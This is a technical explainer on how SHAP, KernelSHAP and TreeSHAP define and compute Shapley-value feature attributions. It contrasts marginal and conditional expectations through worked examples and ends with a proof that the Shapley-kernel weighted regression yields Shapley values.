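# SHAP, KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP: how they compute Shapley values, and whether they use marginal or conditional expectations

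## Shapley values and what it means to remove a feature

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) explains single predictions of a machine-learning model. It assigns each input of the model a positive or negative number, and these numbers add up to the difference between the prediction and a reference value, usually the model's average prediction. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP together with KernelSHAP, an algorithm that works with any model. TreeSHAP, a faster family of algorithms for models made of decision trees, came later.

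SHAP assigns each feature a Shapley value, a quantity from cooperative game theory. Computing these values requires knowing what the model would output if only some of its inputs were known. A trained model does not define that output. There is more than one reasonable way to define it, and the choice changes the Shapley values.

A prediction model is a function f that takes a list of input values, its features, and returns a number. For example, a bank's model might take an applicant's income, age and debts and return a probability of default. M is the number of features, N is the set of all features, and x is the explained input, the case whose prediction we want to explain. Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, call the task of distributing f(x) over the features of x the attribution problem.

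A linear model's prediction is easy to divide among its features. Feature j can receive its coefficient times the difference between its value and its average, β_j(x_j − E[X_j]), and these shares add up exactly to the prediction minus the average prediction. This method fails if the model includes a product such as x1·x2, because the effect of x1 then depends on x2, and some rule has to split their joint effect.

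### The Shapley value

Lloyd Shapley derived such a rule in *A value for n-person games* (1953) for games in which players cooperate for a payoff. A coalition S is any set of players, and v(S) is the payoff its members can secure together. When the rule is applied to a model, the players are features, a coalition is a set of features treated as known, and the value function v gives the model's output when only those features are known.

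Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, defined the value through random orders. Line up the players at random, with every order equally likely, and let P_i be the set of players ahead of player i. Then

φ_i = E[ v(P_i ∪ {i}) − v(P_i) ]

φ_i is the average amount that player i adds when joining the players who came before. One of Shapley's examples has a landlord who owns a cornfield and landless peasants. Suppose there are two peasants, and the crop is worth 6 with one labourer and 9 with two. The landlord does no work, and peasants without a field produce nothing. The landlord adds 0 when joining first, 6 when joining second, and 9 when joining last. Each position is equally likely, so the landlord's value is (0 + 6 + 9)/3 = 5. The peasants are interchangeable, so each gets 2 of the remaining 4.

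Many orders put the same players ahead of i, so one can group them. That gives the coalition form, which most of the SHAP literature uses:

φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every coalition S that does not contain i, including the empty one. The weight is the fraction of the M! possible orders in which the members of S come before i and the remaining players come after. The members of S can be ordered in |S|! ways and the remaining players in (M − |S| − 1)! ways. With three players, the weights are 1/3 for the empty coalition, 1/6 for each coalition of one other player, and 1/3 for the coalition of both others. The landlord again gets (1/3)·0 + (1/6)·6 + (1/6)·6 + (1/3)·9 = 5.

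The Shapley value has four properties:

- Efficiency: the attributions add up to v(N) − v(∅), so nothing is left over.
- Symmetry: two features that add the same amount to every coalition without them receive equal attributions.
- Dummy: a feature that adds nothing to any coalition receives zero.
- Additivity: if v is the sum of two value functions, each attribution is the sum of the attributions under the two.

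The Shapley value is the only rule with all four properties, which is the main reason for preferring it. But the properties apply to v, not to the model f, and Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, warn against confusing the two. A feature that never appears in the formula for f is a dummy for the model, but whether it is also a dummy for v depends on how v handles missing features.

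### What replaces a missing feature

When all features are known, v(N) = f(x). For smaller coalitions, v must be defined another way, because most models cannot run with features missing. For example, a model trained on income, age and debts usually cannot make a prediction from only two of them. To avoid this problem, some early methods trained a separate model for each set of features, but their results describe a collection of models rather than the one that made the prediction.

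Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, found 26 explanation methods that work by removing features, and compared how they remove them. They argue that any removal method that starts from an existing model must agree with that model when all features are present, and that its result must not depend on the explained input's values for the features it treats as removed. Some image methods fail the second condition because they remove a region by blurring it, and a large object such as a mountain can still be visible after blurring.

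Three conventions matter for SHAP. In the formulas below, R is the set of features outside S, and (x_S, X_R) is an input that takes its features in S from the explained input and its features in R from another source.

The baseline version takes the missing values from one fixed reference input b:

v(S) = f(x_S, b_R)

This is exact and takes little compute, since each coalition requires one run of the model. But choosing b is difficult. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a linear model includes a person's gender, the baseline is all zeros, and the explained input is a man. If the data code male as 0, gender receives an attribution of 0. If they code male as 1, so that zero no longer means male, an otherwise equivalent model gives gender an attribution of −10.

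The marginal version replaces the single reference by an average over the population:

v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_R) ], with X_R drawn from p(X_R)

Here p(X_R) is the joint distribution of the missing features, regardless of the values in S. Sampling from it preserves the dependence among the missing features but ignores their dependence on the known ones. In practice, the draws come from background data, a sample of real inputs. Each background row serves as a baseline, so marginal Shapley values are the average of the baseline Shapley values over all rows.

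The conditional version draws the missing features from the cases that match what is known:

v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ], with X_R drawn from p(X_R | X_S = x_S)

Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, explains the difference between marginal and conditional expectations with a small table. The marginal version keeps every row and overwrites the columns in S with the explained input's values. The conditional version keeps only the rows that already have those values. Both versions then run the model on the resulting rows and average the outputs.

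Many papers, including *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), call marginal expectations "interventional" and conditional expectations "observational". Chen and colleagues prefer "marginal" because "interventional" can suggest an intervention in the world, when only the model's inputs are changed.

When the features are independent, the distinction disappears. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining Individual Predictions When Features Are Dependent*, write the conditional version as an integral:

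E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ] = ∫ f(x_S, x_R) p(x_R | x_S) dx_R

If the features are independent, p(x_R | x_S) = p(x_R) for every S, so the integral for the conditional expectation becomes the marginal expectation. Both expectations then give the same v(S) for each coalition S, and therefore the same Shapley values.

The marginal and conditional value functions agree for every model when the features are mutually independent. Zero correlation is not enough, contrary to what Rozenfeld writes. Suppose X1 is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, X2 = X1², and the model returns x2. The two features have zero correlation, but for an explained input with x1 = 0, the conditional v({1}) is 0, since X2 must then be 0, while the marginal v({1}) is 2/3. Some models give equal values without independence, the simplest being one that returns a constant, so Sarpong and Commey (2026) are wrong to write in *Local Additive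 Feature Attribution* that the two value functions agree "only when" the features are mutually independent.

Besides these three, *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus et al., 2026) lists versions that draw each missing feature separately from its own distribution, or uniformly from a range, or only from background cases with a certain model output. The marginal and conditional versions are the ones in common use.

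### A worked example

Suppose a model f = x1(1 + x2) has two features, each 0 or 1. We want to explain its output for the input (1,1), which is 2.

| X1 | X2 | Probability | f |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 2 |

Each feature equals 1 half the time, and the two agree in 80% of cases. Ten rows of data with these proportions would have four with (0,0), four with (1,1), one with (0,1) and one with (1,0).

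With no features known, both versions give the plain average of the predictions:

v(∅) = 0.4·0 + 0.1·0 + 0.1·1 + 0.4·2 = 0.9

When both features are known, v({1,2}) = f(1,1) = 2. The two Shapley values therefore sum to 2 − 0.9 = 1.1 with either marginal or conditional expectations. The two versions differ only in the values they give the coalitions with one known feature.

For the marginal version, overwrite. Setting X1 to 1 in all ten rows leaves five rows with X2 = 0, where the model returns 1, and five with X2 = 1, where it returns 2:

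v({1}) = 0.5·1 + 0.5·2 = 1.5

Setting X2 to 1 in all ten rows leaves five with X1 = 0, where the model returns 0, and five with X1 = 1, where it returns 2:

v({2}) = 0.5·0 + 0.5·2 = 1.0

With two features there are two orders, each with weight 1/2, so the Shapley formula shortens to

φ_1 = ½[ v({1}) − v(∅) ] + ½[ v({1,2}) − v({2}) ]

and φ_2 is the same with the labels exchanged. Therefore

φ_1 = ½(1.5 − 0.9) + ½(2 − 1.0) = 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8

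φ_2 = ½(1.0 − 0.9) + ½(2 − 1.5) = 0.05 + 0.25 = 0.3

For the conditional version, select. Five rows have X1 = 1, and four of those also have X2 = 1, so the probability of X2 = 1 given X1 = 1 is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. The same holds with the features exchanged:

v({1}) = 0.2·1 + 0.8·2 = 1.8

v({2}) = 0.2·0 + 0.8·2 = 1.6

φ_1 = ½(1.8 − 0.9) + ½(2 − 1.6) = 0.45 + 0.2 = 0.65

φ_2 = ½(1.6 − 0.9) + ½(2 − 1.8) = 0.35 + 0.1 = 0.45

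| Version | v(∅) | v({1}) | v({2}) | v({1,2}) | φ_1 | φ_2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0.9 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 2 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1.1 |
| Conditional | 0.9 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 2 | 0.65 | 0.45 | 1.1 |

Both pairs sum to 1.1, as efficiency requires. Most of the difference between them comes from v({2}). Overwriting X2 with 1 changes the prediction in only one of the ten rows, (1,0), where it rises from 1 to 2, so the average rises by 0.1. Selecting the rows with X2 = 1 raises the average by 0.7, because X1 is usually 1 in those rows too. Part of feature 2's conditional Shapley value therefore comes from X2's correlation with X1.

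The same example shows how the marginal answer is built up from baselines. With the baseline (0,0), v(∅) = 0, v({1}) = f(1,0) = 1, v({2}) = f(0,1) = 0 and v({1,2}) = 2, which gives attributions of 1.5 and 0.5. The other three possible baselines work the same way:

| Baseline | Probability | φ_1 | φ_2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0.4 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| (0,1) | 0.1 | 2 | 0 |
| (1,0) | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1,1) | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |

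The probability-weighted averages are 0.4·1.5 + 0.1·2 = 0.8 for φ_1 and 0.4·0.5 + 0.1·1 = 0.3 for φ_2, which equal the marginal attributions. The attributions vary widely from row to row. A feature whose value equals the baseline's always gets zero, however much the model relies on it, which is one reason to average over many baselines.

If the two features were independent, with each still equal to 1 half the time, the average prediction would fall to 0.75. Both versions would then have v({1}) = 1.5 and v({2}) = 1.0, and would give Shapley values of 0.875 for feature 1 and 0.375 for feature 2.

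### Which value function, and how well computed

A SHAP value can differ from what the user wanted for two unrelated reasons. It may be an accurate Shapley value for a different value function v than the user intended, or it may be a poor approximation of the Shapley value for the intended v.

Approximation is hard to avoid because the number of coalitions doubles with every added feature. Ten features have 1,024 coalitions, and thirty have more than a billion. Aas and colleagues put the practical limit for exact calculation at about ten features. Beyond that, general-purpose methods evaluate only a sample of coalitions, while methods for particular kinds of model use the model's structure to avoid listing them all. Chen and colleagues classify 24 algorithms by how they remove features and by how they make the calculation feasible. Most general-purpose strategies for making it feasible can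 be combined with any way of removing features.

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* that the background data are part of the definition of what one is estimating. Replacing the full training data with a few cluster centres to save time changes v, and therefore changes the Shapley values being estimated. The results may be very stable from run to run and still differ from the Shapley values for the full data.

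Shapley's uniqueness theorem settles the attributions once v is fixed, so Sundararajan and Najmi go too far when they argue that the variety of value functions makes it meaningless for explanation. But the theorem doesn't help us choose v, so we can't use Shapley's axioms or more computing to choose between 0.8 and 0.65 for feature 1. With more samples, an estimator of the marginal version approaches (0.8, 0.3), which differs from the conditional answer by 0.15 on each feature. Checking that the attributions add up to the right total won't reveal the mismatch, because both pairs pass.

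## What the 2017 SHAP paper defined

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values with the conditional version of the value function v. But their uniqueness theorem does not depend on that choice, and their general-purpose algorithms replace the conditional expectation with something easier to compute.

### Explanations as simple models

Lundberg and Lee treat an explanation as a simpler model g that approximates f for the input x being explained. The model g takes M binary variables, called simplified inputs. The list x' is the simplified form of x, and z' stands for any list of M zeros and ones. A mapping h_x turns each list back into an input for f, with h_x(x') = x. For tabular data, 1 usually means that a feature is known and 0 that it is missing, so each z' corresponds to a coalition S. For text, 1 can keep a word's count and 0 set it to zero.

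The explanation is a sum:

g(z') = φ_0 + Σ_i φ_i z'_i

Any method that produces explanations of this form is an additive feature attribution method. Lundberg and Lee place six earlier methods in this class. LIME fits a linear model to f's outputs around the explained input. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation pass contributions backwards through a neural network. The other three, Shapley regression values, Shapley sampling values and Quantitative Input Influence (QII), already used Shapley values. The six differ in what a zero means. In DeepLIFT it means that the feature takes a fixed reference value, while in Shapley regression values it means that a new model is trained without the feature.

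### Three axioms and Theorem 1

In this framework the value function is v(S) = f(h_x(z')), where S contains the features that z' marks with a 1. Lundberg and Lee ask for three properties:

- Local accuracy: φ_0 + Σ_i φ_i x'_i = f(x). With φ_0 = v(∅), this is the efficiency property.
- Missingness: if x'_i = 0, then φ_i = 0.
- Consistency: if feature i contributes at least as much to every coalition under model f' as under model f, then φ_i(f', x) ≥ φ_i(f, x).

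Missingness applies to features absent from the input being explained, such as a word that does not occur in a document. If every feature has a value, x' contains only ones and the axiom has no effect. Local accuracy is a stronger requirement because it rules out explanations that only approximate the prediction. One reviewer found this requirement too restrictive, according to the reviews published by the machine-learning conference NIPS (2017).

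Changing the model in the worked example from x1(1 + x2) to x1(1 + 2x2) illustrates consistency. With marginal expectations, feature 2 now contributes 0.2 instead of 0.1 when it comes first, and 1 instead of 0.5 when it comes second. Consistency therefore requires that its attribution not fall, and its Shapley value rises from 0.3 to 0.6.

Theorem 1 of the paper states that only one additive explanation has all three properties, and that its attributions are the Shapley values. The theorem as printed needs two corrections. The smaller is to the formula, which gives coalitions containing feature i the weights that belong to coalitions without it. For the coalition of all features, the formula requires the factorial of −1, which is undefined. Aaron Fisher notes in *The uniqueness of SHAP depends on how you handle external information* that Lundberg and Lee acknowledged the mistake in an erratum.

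More importantly, the three properties do not single out the Shapley value. Suppose we always add feature 1 first and feature 2 second, and credit each with what it adds. In the worked example with marginal expectations, feature 1 gets 1.5 − 0.9 = 0.6 and feature 2 gets 2 − 1.5 = 0.5. These add up to 1.1, so local accuracy holds. Consistency also holds, because if a feature's contribution to every coalition rises, so does its contribution to the one coalition this rule uses. Yet the Shapley values are 0.8 and 0.3.

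Sundararajan and Najmi give a counterexample of this kind, and Fisher proves that any weighted average over the possible orders satisfies the paper's conditions. The missing condition is symmetry. Lundberg and Lee built on a 1985 theorem by the economist Peyton Young, which requires efficiency, symmetry and a monotonicity condition like consistency, but they argued that symmetry was redundant. They had listed it as an assumption in an earlier version of their work, *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016). In *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations*, van Batenburg (2025) argues that their case for redundancy fails because one step, which exchanges two features, already needs symmetry. Van Batenburg restores symmetry as a condition, but only for the features present in x', and proves the corrected theorem.

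Symmetry is a reasonable requirement if features differ only in their contributions. In an example from Fisher, they also differ in when they are usually observed. Doctors almost always examine a suspected arm fracture by hand before ordering an X-ray, and after an X-ray the examination may add nothing. Weighting both orders equally can therefore understate how much the examination helps in practice. Giving the usual order more weight violates symmetry, so the result is no longer the Shapley value.

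Even the corrected theorem takes v as given. Lundberg and Lee write that uniqueness holds "for a given simplified input mapping h_x". The axioms therefore did not justify the choice of conditional expectations, as Sundararajan and Najmi point out. Lundberg and Lee chose them for practical reasons. An expected output can be used when values are missing, and the definition stayed close to the earlier Shapley methods and allowed connections to LIME and DeepLIFT.

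### From a conditional expectation to a single mean input

Equations 9 to 12 of the paper lead from the definition to quantities that are easier to compute. With S for the known features and R for the missing ones, they are:

(9) f(h_x(z')) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ]

(10) = E[ f(x_S, X_R) ], with X_R drawn from p(X_R | X_S = x_S)

(11) ≈ E[ f(x_S, X_R) ], with X_R drawn from p(X_R)

(12) ≈ f(x_S, E[X_R])

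Equation 9 defines SHAP. Here h_x(z') is an input with missing values. The model f usually has no output for such an input, so SHAP uses an expected output instead. This average may not be an output the model can produce. In the worked example, v(∅) is 0.9, although the model only returns 0, 1 or 2.

Equation 10 loses nothing. It is the same expectation, written so that the distribution of the missing features is visible.

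Equation 11 replaces the conditional expectation with the marginal one by dropping the condition on the known features. Lundberg and Lee justify this by assuming that the features are independent, in which case the two expectations are equal. If the features are dependent, the marginal expectation leaves out any information the known features carry about the missing ones, which is why v({2}) falls from 1.6 to 1.0 in the worked example.

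Equation 12 replaces the average output with the output at the average input. This changes nothing if f is linear, but otherwise it ignores the spread of the missing features and any remaining dependence among them. In the worked example, the mean input is (0.5, 0.5), so v(∅) = 0.5 · 1.5 = 0.75 instead of 0.9. The difference of 0.15 is the covariance of X1 and X2, and it raises the sum of the two attributions from 1.1 to 1.25.

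The mean input can also be one that never occurs. No case in the example has a feature value of 0.5, and a model's behaviour there may be arbitrary. Two decision trees that split both features at 0.5 can both reproduce all four outputs of the example, yet differ in which branch takes a value of exactly 0.5. If the lower branch takes it, the tree gives the mean input the same output as (0,0), and equation 12 gives attributions of 1.5 and 0.5. If the upper branch takes it, the tree gives the mean input the same output as (1,1), and both attributions are 0.

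Lundberg and Lee call independence and linearity optional assumptions that simplify the computation. KernelSHAP, which computes Shapley values with a weighted linear regression, can use equation 11 or equation 12. SHAP's documentation page *Math behind LinearExplainer with correlation feature perturbation* later described the marginal version as the form "used by most explainers".

### Whole rows or separate features

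Equation 11 still keeps the dependence among the missing features, because their values all come from the same background row. Suppose a model uses age, height and weight, and only age is known. Copying height and weight from one row keeps tall people heavier on average, but it can also give a five-year-old the height and weight of an adult. Drawing them from two different rows would break the link between height and weight as well.

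Sundararajan and Najmi show with a small example that the two procedures differ. Two binary features are always equal, (0,0) and (1,1) each have probability 0.5, and the model returns x1·x2. Sampling whole rows gives an average output of 0.5. Sampling each feature separately produces (1,1) only a quarter of the time, so the average is 0.25. The model outputs 1 for the explained input (1,1), so the attributions add up to 0.5 with whole rows and 0.75 with separate sampling.

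The table applies all the replacements to the worked example, where v({1,2}) is always 2.

| Replacement for missing features | v(∅) | v({1}) | v({2}) | φ_1 | φ_2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional draws (equation 10) | 0.9 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 0.65 | 0.45 | 1.1 |
| Whole background rows (equation 11) | 0.9 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1.1 |
| Each feature drawn separately | 0.75 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.875 | 0.375 | 1.25 |
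| Mean input (equation 12) | 0.75 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.875 | 0.375 | 1.25 |

Drawing missing features together as whole rows or separately changes only v(∅), because with two features the empty coalition is the only one missing more than one feature. The last two rows of the table agree because the model is x1 + x1·x2, and for independent draws the average of a product equals the product of the averages. For the decision trees above, separate draws would still give 0.875 and 0.375, but using the mean input would not.

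In the formulas of *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence*, Datta, Sen and Zick replace a set of features with values drawn from the joint distribution of that set, and their estimator copies these values from whole rows of the data. Contrary to these formulas, the literature often cites QII as the method that draws each feature separately. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, say it uses the product of the features' separate distributions, in contrast to KernelSHAP, and Sundararajan and Najmi describe it the same way. Datta, Sen and Zick's remark that interventions are "drawn independently from the priors of the given input" may have caused the confusion.

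QII starts with the complete input and randomises more and more features, whereas SHAP starts with no features known and fills them in. Averaging over all orders removes this difference, so for an individual's expected output, QII's joint draws give the same Shapley values as equation 11.

### Linear SHAP

For a linear model f(x) = Σ_j w_j x_j + b, the marginal version gives the simple division described earlier. Adding feature j to a coalition replaces its average by its actual value, so its contribution is the same in every order:

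φ_j = w_j (x_j − E[X_j])

Lundberg and Lee call this Linear SHAP and derive it by assuming that the features are independent. The formula is exact for marginal expectations even without that assumption, but it can be wrong for conditional expectations. For example, with the model f = x1 and the data of the worked example, Linear SHAP gives the input (1,1) attributions of 0.5 and 0. Conditional expectations give v({2}) = 0.8, and therefore Shapley values of 0.35 and 0.15.

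The paper prints the base value as φ_0 = b, which generally violates local accuracy. The attributions add up to Σ_j w_j x_j − Σ_j w_j E[X_j], so reaching f(x) requires

φ_0 = b + Σ_j w_j E[X_j]

This is the average prediction, and it also follows from the derivation by Kumar and colleagues when no features are known. For example, let f = 10 + 2x1 − x2, where x1 has mean 3 and x2 has mean 4. For the input (5,1), f is 19, and the attributions are 2·(5 − 3) = 4 and −1·(1 − 4) = 3. The correct base value is 10 + 6 − 4 = 12, and adding the attributions gives the prediction, 12 + 4 + 3 = 19. Using b = 10 instead gives 17. The printed version is correct only if Σ_j w_j E[X_j] is zero, as when every feature has mean zero.

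A NIPS reviewer asked why the method does not return a linear model's coefficients when the features are 0 or 1. A coefficient is the change in the model's output when a feature goes from 0 to 1, while Linear SHAP gives the change when the feature goes from its average to its actual value. If a feature has coefficient 2 and equals 1 in half of all cases, its attribution is 1 when the feature is 1 and −1 when it is 0.

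### The user studies

Lundberg and Lee also tested whether SHAP values match the way people assign credit. They recruited participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, described a simple scoring rule, and asked them to divide the resulting score among the rule's inputs.

The first study had 30 participants. The sickness score was 5 with only a fever or only a cough, 2 with both symptoms, and 0 with neither. Participants explained a score of 2. Each symptom adds 5 if it comes first and −3 if it comes second, so each has a Shapley value of 1.

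In the second study, 52 participants divided $5 among three men who had answered 5, 4 and 0 questions correctly. The group's profit in dollars was the highest individual score. The Shapley values are $3, $2 and $0 because the first two men equally share the $4 that either could have earned, and the first also gets the extra dollar.

Lundberg and Lee found that participants' answers agreed much more strongly with SHAP than with LIME or DeepLIFT. They reported the most common answer in each group, which does not by itself show how widely participants agreed with each other.

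The sickness study offers little support for the Shapley value in particular. Its two symptoms are interchangeable, so any rule that treats them alike and divides the full score gives 1 and 1. The profit study is more informative, because sharing in proportion to correct answers would give a different split of about $2.78, $2.22 and $0. Neither study tested consistency directly, since that would require participants to compare attributions before and after a change in the scoring rule. The studies also could not favour conditional over marginal expectations, because an absent symptom or player counted as zero and the stories included no population from which to draw missing values.

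One reviewer for NIPS called the claim that SHAP is a superior form of explanation "contentious" and wrote that the two cases had been chosen to favour it. The reviewer's counterexample was a unit in an image network that outputs zero unless its input matches a pattern well enough. When the unit outputs zero for random noise, a person might give every pixel zero importance, but SHAP may give positive importance to pixels that resemble the pattern and negative importance to the others. For a two-input example, let the output be max(0, x1 + x2 − 1), with a baseline of (0,0) and an explained input of (2,−2). The output is zero at both points, yet the attributions are 0.5 and −0.5, because x1 alone would have activated the unit and x2 prevents it. Some users may want to see these opposing effects, while others would find them misleading. The reviewer supported acceptance and later wrote that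 the authors had addressed the concerns.

Agreement on a simple scoring rule also doesn't show that SHAP is useful with a real model. Kumar and colleagues cite a study in which many data scientists misunderstood what a SHAP analysis represents but still used it to judge whether a model was ready for deployment. Another study they cite found no evidence that SHAP helped people assess whether predictions were correct.

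## Why a weighted regression returns Shapley values

KernelSHAP finds Shapley values by fitting a linear model, an approach it shares with LIME. LIME switches parts of the explained input on and off, runs the model on each altered input, and fits a linear function of the on-off variables to the outputs. Altered inputs closer to the explained input get more weight, and a penalty keeps the linear function simple. The coefficients are the explanation. LIME chooses its weights and penalty by rules of thumb. Lundberg and Lee point out that the resulting coefficients are not Shapley values, so they looked for choices that would produce Shapley values.

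Their Theorem 2 gives the answer. Drop the penalty, measure the fit by squared error, and give each coalition of s features the weight

π(s) = (M − 1) / [ C(M,s) · s · (M − s) ]

where C(M,s) is the number of coalitions of size s. This weight function is called the Shapley kernel. Now choose the numbers φ_0, φ_1, …, φ_M that minimise

Σ_S π(|S|) · [ v(S) − φ_0 − Σ_{i∈S} φ_i ]²

with the sum running over all 2^M coalitions. The resulting φ_1, …, φ_M are exactly the Shapley values of v.

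For the empty coalition and the coalition of all features, the formula divides by zero, so the weight is infinite. Any error on these two coalitions would make the whole sum infinite, so the fit has to match them exactly:

φ_0 = v(∅)

φ_0 + φ_1 + … + φ_M = v(N)

The second equation is the efficiency property. Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, avoid infinite weights by minimising the weighted squared error over the other 2^M − 2 coalitions, subject to these two constraints.

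### The regression with two features

In the worked example with marginal expectations, the constraints fix φ_0 at 0.9 and the sum of the two attributions at 1.1. That leaves the two coalitions with one known feature, each with weight 1/(2·1·1) = 1/2. Feature 1 alone raises the output by 0.6 and feature 2 alone raises it by 0.1, so the regression minimises

½(0.6 − φ_1)² + ½(0.1 − φ_2)²

Since φ_2 = 1.1 − φ_1, this equals

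½(0.6 − φ_1)² + ½(1.0 − φ_1)²

The mean of 0.6 and 1.0 has the smallest total squared distance from them, so φ_1 = 0.8 and φ_2 = 0.3, which are the marginal Shapley values found earlier. Feature 1 contributes 0.6 when it comes first and 1.0 when it comes second, so its Shapley value is the mean of the same two numbers. Lundberg and Lee also explain the connection by noting that Shapley values are built from averages and that least squares returns an average.

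With conditional expectations, the gain is 0.9 from feature 1 alone and 0.7 from feature 2 alone, and the total is still 1.1. Feature 1 now contributes 0.9 when it comes first and 1.1 − 0.7 = 0.4 when it comes second. Its conditional Shapley value is the mean of these, 0.65, which leaves 0.45 for feature 2.

The regression returns exact Shapley values whether v(S) is a marginal or a conditional expectation, because the theorem holds however v(S) is defined. Neither the theorem nor the axioms give a reason to prefer one expectation over the other.

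LIME-style weights give a different result. Suppose we keep the marginal values but give the empty coalition weight 1, each single-feature coalition weight 2 and the full coalition weight 4, with no constraints. The best fit then has a base value of about 0.72 and coefficients of about 0.87 and 0.37. Their sum is 1.96, but the prediction is 2, so local accuracy fails.

### Why small and large coalitions count most

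With two or three features, all the finite weights are equal. Differences first appear with four:

| Size s | Number of coalitions | Weight of each | Coalitions with feature 1 but not feature 2 | Total weight of those |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1/4 | 1 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 6 | 1/8 | 2 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 4 | 1/4 | 1 | 1/4 |

The gap widens quickly. With ten features, a coalition of one has weight 1/10 and a coalition of five has weight 1/700.

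SLDS-LMU's lecture slides, *SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanation) Values*, give the intuition that we learn most about a feature when we see it alone or with nearly all the others. That makes the kernel's shape plausible but doesn't explain the exact weights, which are easier to understand by counting coalitions.

To decide how much more feature 1 should get than feature 2, only coalitions that contain one of them and not the other are informative. There are C(M−2, s−1) coalitions of size s that contain feature 1 but not feature 2, because the other s − 1 members come from the remaining M − 2 features. The kernel is the reciprocal of this count, apart from a constant factor, as *Unifying and Optimizing Data Values for Selection via Sequential Decision-Making* (2025) notes:

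π(s) = 1 / [ M · C(M−2, s−1) ]

So for each size, the coalitions that separate the two features have a total weight of 1/M, as the last column of the table shows for M = 4. Individual middle-sized coalitions get less weight because there are more of them. The Shapley formula also gives each size the same total weight, since a feature is equally likely to come at any position in a random order.

With equal weights, the regression would not generally return Shapley values. Suppose a model multiplies three features and ignores a fourth, so f = x1·x2·x3. The explained input is all ones and the baseline is all zeros. Then v(S) is 1 if S contains the first three features, and 0 otherwise. If we keep the two constraints but give every other coalition the same weight, the first three features get 5/16 each and the ignored feature gets 1/16. The Shapley kernel gives 1/3 to each of the first three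 and 0 to the fourth, as the dummy property requires.

### The proof

The proof has three steps: find the condition that holds at the minimum, solve the resulting equations, and compare the solution with the Shapley formula. Like the proof in *Fast Shapley Value Estimation* (2023), this version keeps all M attributions as unknowns.

Let u(S) = v(S) − v(∅) be the gain from coalition S, and let T = v(N) − v(∅) be the total to be divided. Leaving out the empty and full coalitions, we minimise

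Σ_S π(|S|) · [ u(S) − Σ_{j∈S} φ_j ]²

subject to φ_1 + … + φ_M = T. The expression in square brackets is the error on coalition S.

**The condition at the minimum.** Suppose we move a tiny amount of credit from one feature to another, which leaves the total unchanged. At the minimum, no such move can reduce the squared error. This is true only if the weighted errors add up to the same number λ for every feature i:

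Σ_{S∋i} π(|S|) · [ u(S) − Σ_{j∈S} φ_j ] = λ

The sum runs over the coalitions that contain i. Together with the constraint, these are the constrained normal equations. They have a single solution, which is a minimum, because the squared error curves upwards in every direction.

Zhang, van den Brink and colleagues interpret this condition in *Individual weighted excess and least square values* by treating the error on a coalition as its members' dissatisfaction with the division. Least squares then gives every player the same total dissatisfaction, which is the weighted sum over all the coalitions the player belongs to.

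**Solving the equations.** The weights depend only on the size of a coalition. The coalitions containing a given feature therefore have the same total weight A whichever feature we pick, and those containing a given pair have the same total weight B whichever pair we pick. Writing b_i for the weighted sum of the gains u(S) over coalitions that contain i, we can rearrange the condition as

A·φ_i + B·Σ_{j≠i} φ_j = b_i − λ

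The matrix of this system has A everywhere on its diagonal and B everywhere else, which makes it easy to invert. Since the attributions add up to T, the sum over the other features is T − φ_i, and so

(A − B)·φ_i + B·T = b_i − λ

The terms B·T and λ are the same for every feature. Subtracting the average of all M equations removes both:

(A − B)·(φ_i − T/M) = b_i − b̄

where b̄ is the average of b_1, …, b_M. The difference A − B is the total weight of the coalitions that contain i but not some other feature j. We have already seen that this weight is 1/M for each size, and there are M − 1 sizes, so A − B = (M − 1)/M. Hence

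φ_i = T/M + [ M/(M − 1) ] · (b_i − b̄)

Each feature starts with an equal share of the total and gets more or less depending on whether the coalitions it belongs to have above-average gains.

**Reading off the coefficients.** Take a coalition S of size s. Its gain appears in b_j for each of its s members, so it enters the average b̄ with weight π(s)·s/M. If i belongs to S, the gain also enters b_i with weight π(s). The coefficient of u(S) in φ_i is therefore

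- if i is in S: [ M/(M − 1) ] · π(s) · (1 − s/M) = (s − 1)! (M − s)! / M!
- if i is not in S: −[ M/(M − 1) ] · π(s) · s/M = −s! (M − s − 1)! / M!

The Shapley formula has the same coefficients, with v(S) counted positively when i has just joined to form S and negatively when i is about to join S. The term T/M gives the full and empty coalitions coefficients of 1/M and −1/M, which also match the Shapley formula. Each gain u(S) also contains −v(∅), but these terms cancel because the positive coefficients for each coalition size add up to 1/M and the negative ones to −1/M, so the regression returns the Shapley values.

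The landlord and two peasants from the first section provide a check. The crop is worth 6 with one labourer and 9 with two, and all the finite weights are 1/3. For the landlord, b = (0 + 6 + 6)/3 = 4. For each peasant, b = (0 + 6 + 0)/3 = 2. The average b is 8/3, so the landlord gets 3 + 1.5·(4 − 8/3) = 5 and each peasant gets 3 + 1.5·(2 − 8/3) = 2, as before.

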